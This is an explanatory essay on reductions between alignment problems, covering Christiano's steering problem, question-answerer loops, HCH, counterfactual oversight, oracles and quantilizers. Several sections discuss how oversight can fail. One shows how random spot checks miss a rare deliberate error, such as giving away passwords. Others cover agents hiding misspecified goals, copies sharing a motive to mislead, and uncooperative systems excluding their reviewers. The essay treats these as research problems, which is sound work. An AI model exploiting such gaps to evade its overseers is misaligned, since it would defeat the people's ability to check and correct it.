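# Reductions between alignment problems for different kinds of AI capability

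## What it means to reduce one alignment problem to another

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Some of these systems forecast, some answer questions, and some act, for example by booking a flight and adding it to a calendar. A reduction between alignment problems is an argument that an aligned system of one kind, say a forecaster, is enough to build an aligned system of another kind, say one that acts. If the argument holds, researchers need to align only the easier kind and can build the other from it. People have made such arguments since 2014, including new ones in 2026.

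Whether a reduction works depends a good deal on exactly what it assumes, so the terms need careful definition. Many reductions stem from a single question.

### The steering problem

In *The steering problem* (2014), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, asked whether a programmer who has black boxes with human-level cognitive abilities can use them to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. A black box here is a component that the programmer knows only by its inputs, its outputs and a stated guarantee of how well it performs. The essay's definitions are still useful, although Christiano noted when he republished an abridged version in 2018 that later posts in the same series had superseded most of the original.

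Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. The programmer could write down what makes a conference good, but the requirements are so many and varied that a complete list may be impossible. The AI could imitate successful organisers, but it would never do better than they do, and would probably do worse unless somebody explained which features of their work matter and why. Or the programmer could have it maximise the client's satisfaction, but the result would then depend on how satisfaction is measured. A thorough evaluation adds greatly to the cost of the conference, and a superficial one yields a conference designed to do well on superficial measures. People who delegate work face the same difficulty, and much of it goes away when the other person cares how things turn out.

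Christiano thinks the boxes would be harder to use for some purposes than for others, which makes the gap matter more. A programmer could probably use them to build a company that runs itself and maximises its own growth very effectively, because growth is easy to define. Such companies might displace ordinary ones, pay people to protect them, campaign for changes in policy, and be hard to remove even after they had stopped serving anyone's interests.

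### Abilities as black boxes

To make the question precise, Christiano picks a specific person, Hugh, and assumes boxes that match Hugh's abilities. (Hugh has a computer, so he can view camera data as pictures.) The boxes differ in their inputs, their outputs and how the outputs are scored. A capability type is a combination of these three.

A question-answerer takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. The statement can be in ordinary language, such as "A third party will win the US presidency in 2016," or it can be about a computation, such as "This program will output 1." The question-answerer is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's.

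A predictor gives probabilities for data it has not seen. Christiano's version is an online learner, meaning it receives examples one at a time. After any sequence of labelled examples, such as bird photographs labelled by species, the box predicts the label of the next one. On average, its predictions must be at least as good as Hugh's.

A reinforcement learner is one kind of agent, a system that chooses actions over time and thereby changes its surroundings. It interacts with an environment and periodically receives a numerical reward. Its score is the sum of those rewards, with later ones counting for less. To be Hugh-level, it must do as well as Hugh would from any point onward, whatever it has observed up to then.

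In a follow-up post, *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano uses a tidier variant. The learner goes through a series of separate episodes and receives one reward for each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the learner is competitive with a given policy if its total reward, over any sequence of episodes, is almost as large as the total that policy would have earned. The shortfall is the regret. If the policy would have earned r*ₜ in episode t and the learner earned rₜ, the regret over T episodes is

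(r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T).

Regret is easy to misread because it is a total and doesn't show how losses are spread across episodes. Suppose the reward in each episode is between 0 and 1, and the regret after 10,000 episodes is 50. The learner may have lost 0.005 in every episode, or it may have lost the full reward of 1 in fifty episodes and nothing in the rest.

One box on the list offers unlimited computation, so it can run any algorithm in a single step. In a sense it is Hugh-level at every task that anyone can state precisely. Its owner could find the best move in any chess position, or the conference programme that scores highest on any formula for conference quality. But somebody has to supply that formula, and the missing formula was the original problem. Simulating a person does not obviously help either. In a later post, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano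 writes that even with a perfectly accurate model of a person and unlimited time to think, he does not know what kind of algorithm could pick out which of the person's statements are errors. He has also tried counting a judgment as an error if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation, so he leaves the matter open. Unlimited computation may be enough, but it is far from clear how to use it, which is some evidence that steering is hard for reasons other than a shortage of ability.

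Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are not on the 2014 list. Developers train them in large part to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and in that respect a language model is a predictor. Developers then usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to give responses that people rate highly, and the public uses the result as a question-answerer. It also becomes an agent when it is connected to a browser and a payment service. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines an agentic task as one that requires planning actions and then executing them, and its running example is booking a flight. One system can therefore belong to several capability types at once, which complicates any argument that assumes just one.

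Christiano acknowledges two weaknesses of this setup in his blog post *Scalable AI control*. The steering problem is imprecise, and the abilities that people actually develop may not match the well-defined categories. He defends the setup in the original essay by arguing that, since the problem is already hard for simple, cleanly stated abilities, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it disappears for messy ones.

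### What "as useful as Hugh" means

Hugh is well-motivated, meaning he is trying to make the user's project succeed. Christiano defines when a program P is as useful as Hugh by imagining one more box, H, which simulates Hugh or consults him remotely and takes as long to run as the other boxes. P is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if anyone can efficiently turn any project that uses H for that purpose into one that uses P instead. The new project must not take much longer, use much more computation or human labour, or have significant additional side effects.

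This definition requires only an efficient way to convert one thing into another, regardless of what P is like inside. Computer scientists call such a conversion a reduction.

A small example shows how reductions work. Suppose a calculator can add, subtract, halve and square, but has no key for multiplication. Its owner can still multiply, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

Problem B reduces to problem A if there is a method for turning any solution of A into a solution of B with an acceptable amount of extra work. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring. Someone who can square numbers can multiply 7 by 5 by squaring their sum, 12, to get 144, subtracting their squares, 49 and 25, and halving the remaining 70 to get 35. Similarly, "the safe agent reduces to the honest predictor" means that whoever has the honest predictor can use it to build the safe agent.

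If B reduces to A, anyone who can solve A can also solve B, so A must be at least as hard as B, apart from the work of conversion. The word "reduces" misleads people because it suggests that A is the smaller problem. The conversion has to be easy, because otherwise it could solve B without any help from A. If the owner of the calculator worked out 7 times 5 by repeated addition and then pressed the squaring key without using the result, the squaring key would have contributed nothing.

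### Starting from a capability, or from an aligned system

People often confuse two kinds of claim that are both called reductions. A capability-to-alignment reduction constructs an aligned agent from a system that is only assumed to be capable, for example at prediction, question-answering, or collecting reward. The steering problem is to find reductions of this kind. An alignment-to-alignment reduction constructs an aligned agent from a system that is already aligned, such as a question-answerer that honestly reports what it has worked out.

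A successful capability-to-alignment reduction would solve the target alignment problem for everyone who has the capability, whereas users of an alignment-to-alignment reduction still have to find a way to get the aligned component. Suppose a company has a question-answerer that does very well on every question whose answer the company's graders know. The company can't conclude that it is honest about other questions, because it might give whatever answer the graders would find convincing. So the company can't yet rely on a construction that needs an honest question-answerer.

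This confused one commenter on the 2018 version of "The Steering Problem". The commenter could not see how the essay fitted the series it introduced, because the essay asks how to make good use of an already trained system with human-level performance, whereas the rest of the series is about how to train an aligned system from scratch.

The boundary between ability and alignment is also not entirely sharp. Christiano's guarantee for the question-answerer covers every question, including those whose answers no one can check. If the box gave flattering falsehoods on such questions, it would be predictably worse than Hugh, assuming Hugh answers truthfully, and would break the guarantee. The definition of ability therefore includes part of what most people would call honesty. Developers can observe a real system's performance only on the questions they ask it, so when they generalize to all questions,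 they are making an assumption about its alignment as much as about its skill.

### Four tests for a reduction

The premise of a reduction is the aligned component, together with any other condition that the argument takes as given. Four questions help in judging whether the reduction is worth anything:

- Does the construction keep the capability at tolerable cost?
- Does alignment survive the component's errors?
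- Is the premise easier than the conclusion?
- Can anyone check the premise?

Cost comes first because a safe system can't protect anyone if it is too expensive to use. In *The steering problem*, Christiano objects that having people approve every decision, the obvious way to make capable machines safe, would cost too much if a million humans had to oversee a billion or a trillion human-level machines. Some decisions also come too fast for a person to review, and others are too hard, as they would be for a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists. Operations without human oversight would then tend to outcompete those with it.

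In slides from January 2017, also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano gave a standard for how efficient an aligned system must be. The benchmark is any AI system that works, whether or not it is aligned, and it is built from certain ingredients, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The task is to use the same ingredients to build an "aligned analog", a system that is aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, with a method that keeps working as the ingredients improve. A system that meets this standard is called competitive. Each benchmark sets a different problem, so a solution for reinforcement learners need not work for predictors. If no competitive analog exists, builders have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and stopping them becomes a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the best analog comes to the standard. "Nearly" has no fixed value,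 but Christiano says in the blog post that he would be very happy with a technique that made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy.

Strictly speaking, the premise of a reduction that takes little extra work can never be easier to achieve than its conclusion because, as with squaring, anyone who has the premise also has the conclusion. A good reduction can still show that the conclusion was easier than it looked, by reaching it through a component that people have some idea how to build. A bad reduction moves the difficulty to a place where it is harder to see. For example, a box that honestly answers every question would also answer the question of what its operator would most want done next, so a construction that relies on that answer assumes most of what it was meant to provide.

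Machine learning researchers have met a version of this. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) summarises about a decade of work on splitting complicated learning problems into simple ones, and warns that the splitting may create parts that no learner can solve well. In its example, a single measurement places three classes of object at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A common method trains one yes-or-no classifier per class. A linear classifier can cut the line only once, and no single cut separates the objects at 2 from those at both 1 and 3, so that classifier does badly even though the full problem is easy. Training a classifier for each pair of classes instead avoids the trouble, because one cut is enough to separate any two classes.

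The premise of a reduction is easier to check for a predictor than for most components, because anyone can eventually compare its predictions with the actual data. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano counts this as the big advantage of his construction from a very powerful predictor. He calls his construction from a question-answerer hard to test, since it relies on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. He is least sure of his construction from a reinforcement learner, which would also be the most widely applicable. When no one can settle a question, observers can't tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, so a reduction that assumes honesty on such questions needs some further argument for that assumption.

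### How errors add up

Unlike the squaring key, which is exact, learned components make mistakes, and a construction may call them thousands of times. If each call fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 calls is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 10,000 calls, at least one failure is almost certain. To bring the risk over 1,000 calls down to 1%, the component would have to fail only about once in 100,000 calls.

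Whether one failure matters depends on the construction. Some constructions can tolerate a single error, but when every step builds on the last, one error can make every later step wrong. A single failure may also be unacceptable if the component decides whether an action is safe.

The recipe with one yes-or-no classifier per class is a milder case because the combined error is bounded. With k classes and an average classifier error rate of ε, Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the combined system errs at most (k − 1)ε of the time, so ten classes and 1% error give at most 9%. But the system can still do worse than necessary when every classifier is optimal. If the true probabilities of three classes are 40%, 30% and 30%, each classifier's best answer is "no", since no class reaches 50%. The system then has to guess, and it is wrong two times in three, whereas naming the most likely class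 would be wrong only 60% of the time. Having each classifier output a probability instead of a yes or no fixes this. Optimal components therefore do not guarantee an optimal system, and there is no obvious reason why alignment should carry over more easily than accuracy does.

The figure of 63% holds only if errors are independent, and real errors are not. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple task, keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a table, and supplied both the table and the plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model tested in this part of the study fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, so a model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models that reasoned at length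 before answering did not show this effect.

Redundancy is the usual remedy: ask several times and take the most common answer. It can work astonishingly well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of the model and repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. If a single call is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

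1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The real run contained no errors. But the calculation again assumes independent errors, and some moves drew wrong answers on both of the first two votes far more often than chance would predict. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these correlated errors by discarding responses that were too long or badly formatted. They also supplied the correct strategy in advance.

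Using different models instead of calling one repeatedly does not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both models are accurate. One pair with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of such questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

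If all 1,000 calls fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure is just 0.1%, compared with 63% if they fail independently. When a failure does come, though, every call fails at once, so no vote will reveal it. This may be a good trade for ordinary arithmetic slips, but it is a bad one when the fault lies in the component's aims. Copies of one system share whatever aims their training gave them, so a thousand copies with the same reason to mislead would all return the same false answer. Christiano's constructions do not cover this case. He assumes that errors are very small, or come mostly early in training, or that no small set of decisions is critical. He lists as an open problem the design of algorithms that can survive even a modest number of adversarial failures, which may be correlated across different AIs.

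## From a question-answerer to an agent

Christiano turns a question-answerer into an agent by putting it in a loop. Each time the agent has to choose between two options, it asks the question-answerer which one the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, then takes the option the question-answerer rates more probable. Choosing between two options at a time is enough for any task, because a program can spell out any message or command in binary. A 1,000-character email, at eight binary digits per character, takes 8,000 questions.

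The premise that the box is honest contains much of the conclusion, but Christiano also spells out what the question has to mean for a machine to answer it, and proves that the loop itself loses none of the box's ability.

### What the construction assumes

- Nobody can describe a way of drawing questions at random for which they would expect some reference human, such as Hugh, to be right more often than the box.
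- The box understands a language at least as expressive as mathematical notation. English would make everything easier, so Christiano works with the least convenient case, a box that accepts only precise mathematical statements.
- The programmer can define the user precisely, by giving examples of what the user does in various situations and specifying a rule for learning a model from them.
- The programmer can also define "at great length", by describing a simple virtual environment in which the modelled user thinks before answering. The thinking may take so long that the user becomes smarter, develops new branches of science or simulates an entire civilisation.
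- At the end, the user gives each possible outcome a utility, a score between 0 and 1, and picks one of the two options at random. The difference between the options' probabilities equals the difference between the utilities they lead to. If one option leads to 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the user picks the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4.
- The agent keeps no memory between decisions. Christiano makes this assumption only for simplicity, since the question could include the contents of the agent's memory.

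This reflection is a program far too long for anyone ever to run, but the box can still assign probabilities to its output because that output is precisely defined. In the same way, a person who can't calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π can sensibly give each possible digit a one in ten chance.

Christiano (2012) had tried to define such a reflection before, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The paper took up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of describing what is good indirectly, by describing how to find out. Christiano did not consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences.

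It may look strange that the user, after all that thought, picks at random. An example from another of Christiano's essays, *Approval directed agents*, shows why a plain choice of the better option would be dangerous. An agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects the overseer to know for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer simply named the better option, "cross" would be the right answer with probability 99%, and the agent would cross. Now suppose that a safe crossing is worth 1, a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995, and that the overseer picks at random in the way described. The expected lead of "cross" over "detour" is

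0.99 × 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.995 = −0.005,

so the agent takes the detour. The random choice makes a wrong answer cost accuracy in proportion to the harm it does.

### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the agent described above and B any other AI that has the same decisions to make. An answer is right if it matches what the user would pick after reflection. Christiano's theorem is that if running B leads to a higher expected utility than running A, by the user's judgment after reflection, then B is also the better question-answerer on a set of questions that anyone can find by running B. For a random question that comes up in the run, B's answer is more likely to be right than A's.

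The proof replaces A's decisions with B's one at a time. Say there are T decisions. Let V₀ be the expected utility if A makes all of them, V₁ the expected utility if B makes the first and A the rest, and so on up to V_T, the expected utility if B makes them all.

Take question k in B's run. B has made the first k − 1 decisions. If A would now choose the same option as B, then V_k equals V_{k−1}, and the two are equally likely to be right. If they would choose differently, B's option leads to V_k and A's option to V_{k−1}. (The question is about agent A, so the reflecting user assumes that A will make all the later decisions.) The user's way of picking at random turns this difference in utility into an equal difference in probability. Either way,

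P(B is right on question k) − P(A is right on question k) = V_k − V_{k−1}.

Adding these up over the whole run, every value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀.

The right-hand side is B's utility minus A's. Dividing it by T gives B's average lead in accuracy, which is positive whenever B does better.

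For instance, suppose that A's run is worth 0.60 and B's 0.75, and that there are three decisions. The values in between might be these:

| B decides | A decides | Expected utility | B's lead in accuracy on its latest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all three | 0.60 | |
| the first | the second and third | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| the first two | the third | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| all three | nothing | 0.75 | +0.09 |

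The leads add up to 0.15, or an average of 0.05 per decision. B is worse than A on the second question, but a tester who picked one of the three at random would find B right 5 percentage points more often than A.

The theorem is useful when B is the reference human, answering the same questions. If the human's run were predictably better than the agent's, the human would be right more often than the box on the questions in that run, which the first assumption rules out. The agent therefore does at least as well as the human would in its place. More generally, nobody can get a better outcome than A's without building a better question-answerer.

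On a task with 10,000 decisions, however, the gap of 0.15 is an average lead of only 0.000015 per decision, which would be hard to detect by testing. Small inaccuracies also add up. If A's answers are on average just 0.0001 less likely to be right than B's, the loss over 10,000 decisions is 1, the whole distance between the best possible outcome and the worst. The theorem also only compares A with other question-answerers, so if every available one is poor at questions about the user's reflection, A may be as good as any of them and still do badly.

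### Considered judgment

All of this measures success by what the user would conclude after reflection, and that conclusion might be bad. Someone who thought for thousands of years in a virtual environment might stop caring about the real world, or decide that it was a simulation too. Nobody can run the reflection, so nobody can check the definition or give the box an example of the kind of question it will have to answer. Christiano finds these problems troubling but does not think they rule out the proposal. If the system failed, he would expect it simply not to work, rather than to cause harm.

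In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he replaces the one endless reflection with a great many short ones. A person gets a question and a few days to answer it, with a computer, friends to consult and the chance to run experiments. The person can also call a function J, which instantly answers any question. Write R(J) for the answers that the person gives with J's help. J reflects the person's considered judgment if

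J = R(J),

in other words, if the person, after a few days with J's help, would give the same answers that J gives at once. Christiano limits questions and answers to files of at most a gigabyte, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random. Randomness matters because of cases like a contrary person who asks J the very question at hand and then gives the opposite answer. No definite yes or no can satisfy the equation for that person, but a fair coin can.

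A person's considered judgment can be far better than their unaided judgment. Suppose the person is asked whether White can force a win from some chess position. For each move White could make, they ask J whether White still wins, and they answer yes if any of the replies is yes. They only need to judge checkmates and draws directly. Someone who loses most games of chess could therefore have perfect considered judgment about the game.

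It is uncertain whether the method extends to less tidy questions. A four-year-old who thought carefully about political economy would hardly improve on their first reaction, and a wiser observer might think the same of an adult. Christiano responds that adults know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the answer, so there may be a threshold that adults have passed and small children have not.

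Some solutions of the equation are also bad. If a game of chess can return to an earlier position, the answer for that position may depend on itself, and then a wrong answer can be as consistent as the right one. In the worst case, J would answer every question with a text that makes whoever reads it give the same text as their own answer. Christiano thinks that a careful person could catch such failures, because J's help makes it easy to examine every step of the reasoning in great detail, but he has no proof.

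### Answers that nobody checks

Considered judgment has a practical advantage over the endless reflection. Once J exists, a person can spend a few days on a question and compare the result with J's answer. It is hard, though, to choose which questions to check. Most gigabyte-sized files are gibberish, so a system could be right on 99.999% of random questions and wrong on every meaningful one. Christiano proposes training the system to predict which questions it will face and drawing the training questions from those predictions. That works for typical questions but helps less with rare ones, and a tester can easily pick the wrong kind of question even with today's systems. For example, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the short descriptions and ready-made options of a questionnaire with the tools, memory and long histories that an agent works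 with.

Rare questions matter most if something selects the errors for the damage they do. Suppose one of an agent's 10,000 decisions is whether to give a stranger the company's passwords, and the wrong choice takes the utility from 0.60 to 0. The error lowers accuracy by 0.60 on that question but by only 0.00006 on average over the run, and a tester who checks 100 of the decisions at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. An ordinary mistake would seldom fall on that decision, but a box with its own aims could err there deliberately. In principle, an outsider could also cause the error. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano describes how an attacker might steer a system that predicts its user, by giving it reason to doubt that it is dealing with the real user. He thinks this is probably not a fatal problem, since training and some insight into the system's reasoning should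 help, but he sees no reliable way to rule it out.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Some other AI would have kept the passwords, and that AI would be the better question-answerer, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find it. Getting honest answers where nobody can check them is a separate research problem.

### Approval-directed agents

A shorter reflection removes some of these difficulties. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur takes whichever action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate most highly. The general rule still has Hugh consider each action at length, but when Christiano writes the question for a box that understands English, he gives Hugh only a few hours to rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1. A few hours at a desk are close enough to normal life that Hugh's values and beliefs are unlikely to drift far, and the resulting rating is easier to predict.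 Developers could also occasionally ask the real Hugh to rate an action.

The drawback is that an action has to look good to Hugh as well as to Arthur. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, and would lose to a program that chose moves that are actually good. Christiano suggests several ways around this. Hugh could rate smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. Because the ratings are hypothetical, each of billions of small decisions could get hours of Hugh's imagined attention. Hugh could also have assistants, including earlier versions of Arthur. Even so, an AI inventing new materials might consider steps that Hugh couldn't understand in a few hours. One of Christiano's biggest concerns is that the overseer might have to be extremely powerful, though he is "cautiously optimistic" that it need not be.

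Rating small steps may also violate an assumption of the theorem. The proof relied on the differences between steps coming from a single set of utilities, so that they added up to the difference between whole runs. Ratings made in a few hours each may not be consistent in this way, in which case Arthur could reach an outcome Hugh doesn't like through a series of steps that Hugh rated well.

Christiano's main argument for approval-directed agents is that they fail gracefully. If the overseer, Hugh, rates actions carelessly, the agent, Arthur, becomes careless too, and someone soon notices. An agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem. An approval-directed agent might also hide a problem if its developers accidentally specified the wrong overseer, because a clever impostor would approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, to keep him from fixing the mistake.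 Christiano thinks a botched definition of Hugh is unlikely to pick out another intelligent being, but he worries more about agents that learn approval from examples, since someone other than Hugh might enter the ratings.

Arthur might also pursue goals internally, for instance by choosing calculations because they help to predict Hugh. Taking the highest-rated of a very large number of actions is risky for a similar reason, since the search may find one whose description misleads Hugh. Christiano would therefore have Arthur choose its internal steps by Hugh's approval too, down to the level where a program just executes its next instruction. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build such a system. At first he doubted that developers could do so by black-box search, which selects agents for their behaviour with little insight into how they work.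 He later decided that they probably could, and made the black-box case his main priority.

### Oracles and tools

An oracle AI is one that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that people act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this gives an oracle an indirect way to act on the world, which would be worrying if it had goals about the world.

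Even an oracle that only tries to be accurate can do harm when its predictions influence what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the oracle announces a 2% risk, but a 99% chance if it announces 99%, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Both announcements would be accurate. But the expected squared error is 0.0196 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so an oracle that chose its announcements to minimize this error would cause the bank run. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes an oracle that answers as if nobody will read the answer. Its developers hide a few answers, chosen at random, and score only those, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers.

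Christiano's agent is less exposed to this problem because it asks about an imagined reflection, whose result no announcement can change. But its answers lead directly to actions, so no reader can reject a bad answer first. The loop also shows that restricting an AI to answering questions gives little protection, because anyone with access to the box can write a similar loop and replace the question about the user's considered judgment with "Which option would make me richest?" *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that an oracle which helped defenders more than attackers would already need some alignment with human values.

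In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for something similar to an oracle. He criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then displays the result and an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so he expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, with no reason to trick anyone.

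Stuart Armstrong replied in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool asked for the best plan will look for the best use of its owner's resources, and that the most powerful of those resources may be the tool itself. The best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent.

A second reply is that agents will outcompete tools. The independent writer Gwern gives the fullest version in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human reviewer takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process, so the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the reviewer. The reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that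 agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can also decline to act, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool. That last argument is about the best possible agent, which training may not find, and it doesn't consider safety.

Companies now sell AI agents, as Gwern argued they would. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), ChatGPT's agent mode and Microsoft Copilot can watch a user's screen and control the keyboard and mouse. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives user demand as the commercial reason for building agents. But intelligence has depended less on acting than Gwern's argument suggests, since developers still train language models in large part by having them predict fixed text. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*,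 objected to treating advanced AI as a single rational agent and described general intelligence as a comprehensive range of AI services.

Christiano's construction is meant to produce an agent, so commercial pressure towards agents is no objection to it. The argument about intelligence is a stronger objection, because a box that can't investigate anything may fall behind one that can. The loop can partly make up for this by investigating for the box. If the user would want an experiment, the right action is to run it, and the result can be included in the next question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) would also let a predictor use tools such as databases and simulations, provided that they reduce its error on the current question and that training never rewards it for the effects of its tool calls on the world. The paper leaves the design of a full agent with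 such tools to later work.

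## From a predictor of people to a useful assistant

An agent can also copy a person directly. Its programmer chooses someone helpful, say Hugh, records how he handles requests, and trains a predictor on the records. To choose each action, the program gives the predictor the current situation, samples an action from the predicted probabilities, and carries it out. *The steering problem* presents this as perhaps the most straightforward way to get useful behaviour without writing down a goal. The programmer doesn't have to define a good conference if Hugh knows how to run one, and with a good enough predictor the agent would be exactly as useful as he is.

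One of Christiano's three objections is that a copy of Hugh, like the AI that imitates conference organisers, never does better than Hugh. It therefore stops being competitive once the same technology can do more than he can.

Imperfect predictions can also make the copy much worse than the original. Suppose Hugh always makes a backup before he wipes a disk, and the copy gets 99% of his steps right. Once in a while it will skip the backup and then, like Hugh, wipe the disk. Hugh never skips the backup, so his records don't show what he would do next, and the copy's later predictions are likely to be even less accurate.

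Finally, predicting a person accurately is a superhuman skill. If Alice does what she thinks Bob would do, she may do worse than she would by following her own judgment, no matter how clever Bob is. An average chess player may guess correctly that a grandmaster would sacrifice the queen, but not know how to continue.

Christiano's approval-directed agent avoids some of this, because Hugh only has to recognise a good action. Other proposals keep the imitation but change either the person's circumstances or how the program uses the predictions.

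### Humans consulting HCH

Hugh can do more with help, so one way to exceed his abilities is to copy a Hugh who has assistants. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. This means Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive abbreviation of the title.

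Suppose each copy works for an hour and may ask ten questions. If the consulting stops three levels below Hugh, one answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of work. At six levels, it draws on 1,111,111 hours, or about 127 years. But no copy works for more than an hour, so this only helps with problems people can split into hour-sized pieces.

HCH is a version of considered judgment, which Christiano defined by the equation J = R(J). A commenter on the essay objected that HCH too might have weird solutions. Stopping the recursion at a fixed depth removes the ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom then answer without help.

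Nobody can run the endless version of HCH, but a predictor P can stand in for every copy of Hugh. Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is easier to implement than having P predict the ideal HCH's answer, because P only has to predict one Hugh at a time, but the answers will generally be worse.

HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and Christiano's intuition is that it would be less capable. Caution also reduces capability, because a Hugh who distrusts strange answers from his copies gets less out of them, but he is more likely to end up with a system that reflects his interests. Whether a prudent person can get both capability and a system that reflects their interests is an open question, and it also applies to amplification, the training method that grew out of this idea.

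### A person who is almost never asked

People can order each of a machine's actions, watch the machine and override it, or leave it alone. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* lists these three options, and Christiano adds a fourth, in which the machine does what it predicts a person would have told it to do.

*Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes that the system flip a biased coin each time it needs feedback, with a small probability of heads, say 0.001%. On heads, the system consults a person, whose feedback may arrive long after the decision. Whether or not the coin comes up heads, the system predicts the feedback the person would give if it did, and acts on that prediction.

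A system that makes a million decisions a day would then consult people about ten times a day. They can spend hours on each case, and Christiano suggests that a whole democracy could take the place of the person. The consultations supply training data and keep the reviewers in practice. The predictor can't tell how the coin will land, so it can't predict well only on the decisions that somebody will review. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that this scheme applies Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle, which answers as if nobody will read the answer, to imitating humans.

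This partly gets around Hugh's ceiling, because the machine can make the plans and use the predicted Hugh only to object to them. If the predictor is strong, any failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that would also have happened with a person in charge. A weak predictor will miss things that a person would have caught, but it isn't pursuing different preferences. Developers can compare the AI with a person on the spot by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and checking which of the two came closer to their conclusion. Christiano thinks a system that passed this test would answer the most common human rights concerns about autonomous weapons, but not his own larger worry that such weapons make killing cheap.

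Like other random checks, the method does little to prevent rare disasters, because the chance that anyone reviews a particular decision is 1 in 100,000, and the review may come too late. The method also requires the system to cooperate. An uncooperative system would have many opportunities to exclude people, as it would under any other form of supervision.

### Quantilizers

A program can also do better than Hugh by choosing among the actions Hugh might take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much risk this adds. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal, the quantilizer, which ranks a person's possible actions by some imperfect measure of success, such as profit, and picks at random from the best 10%, or some other fraction q.

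Let D(a) be the probability that Hugh takes action a. Under the quantilizer, an action in the best fraction q has probability D(a)/q, an action outside it has probability 0, and an action on the boundary has a probability in between. When q = 1, the quantilizer imitates Hugh. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that takes the highest-scoring action Hugh might take.

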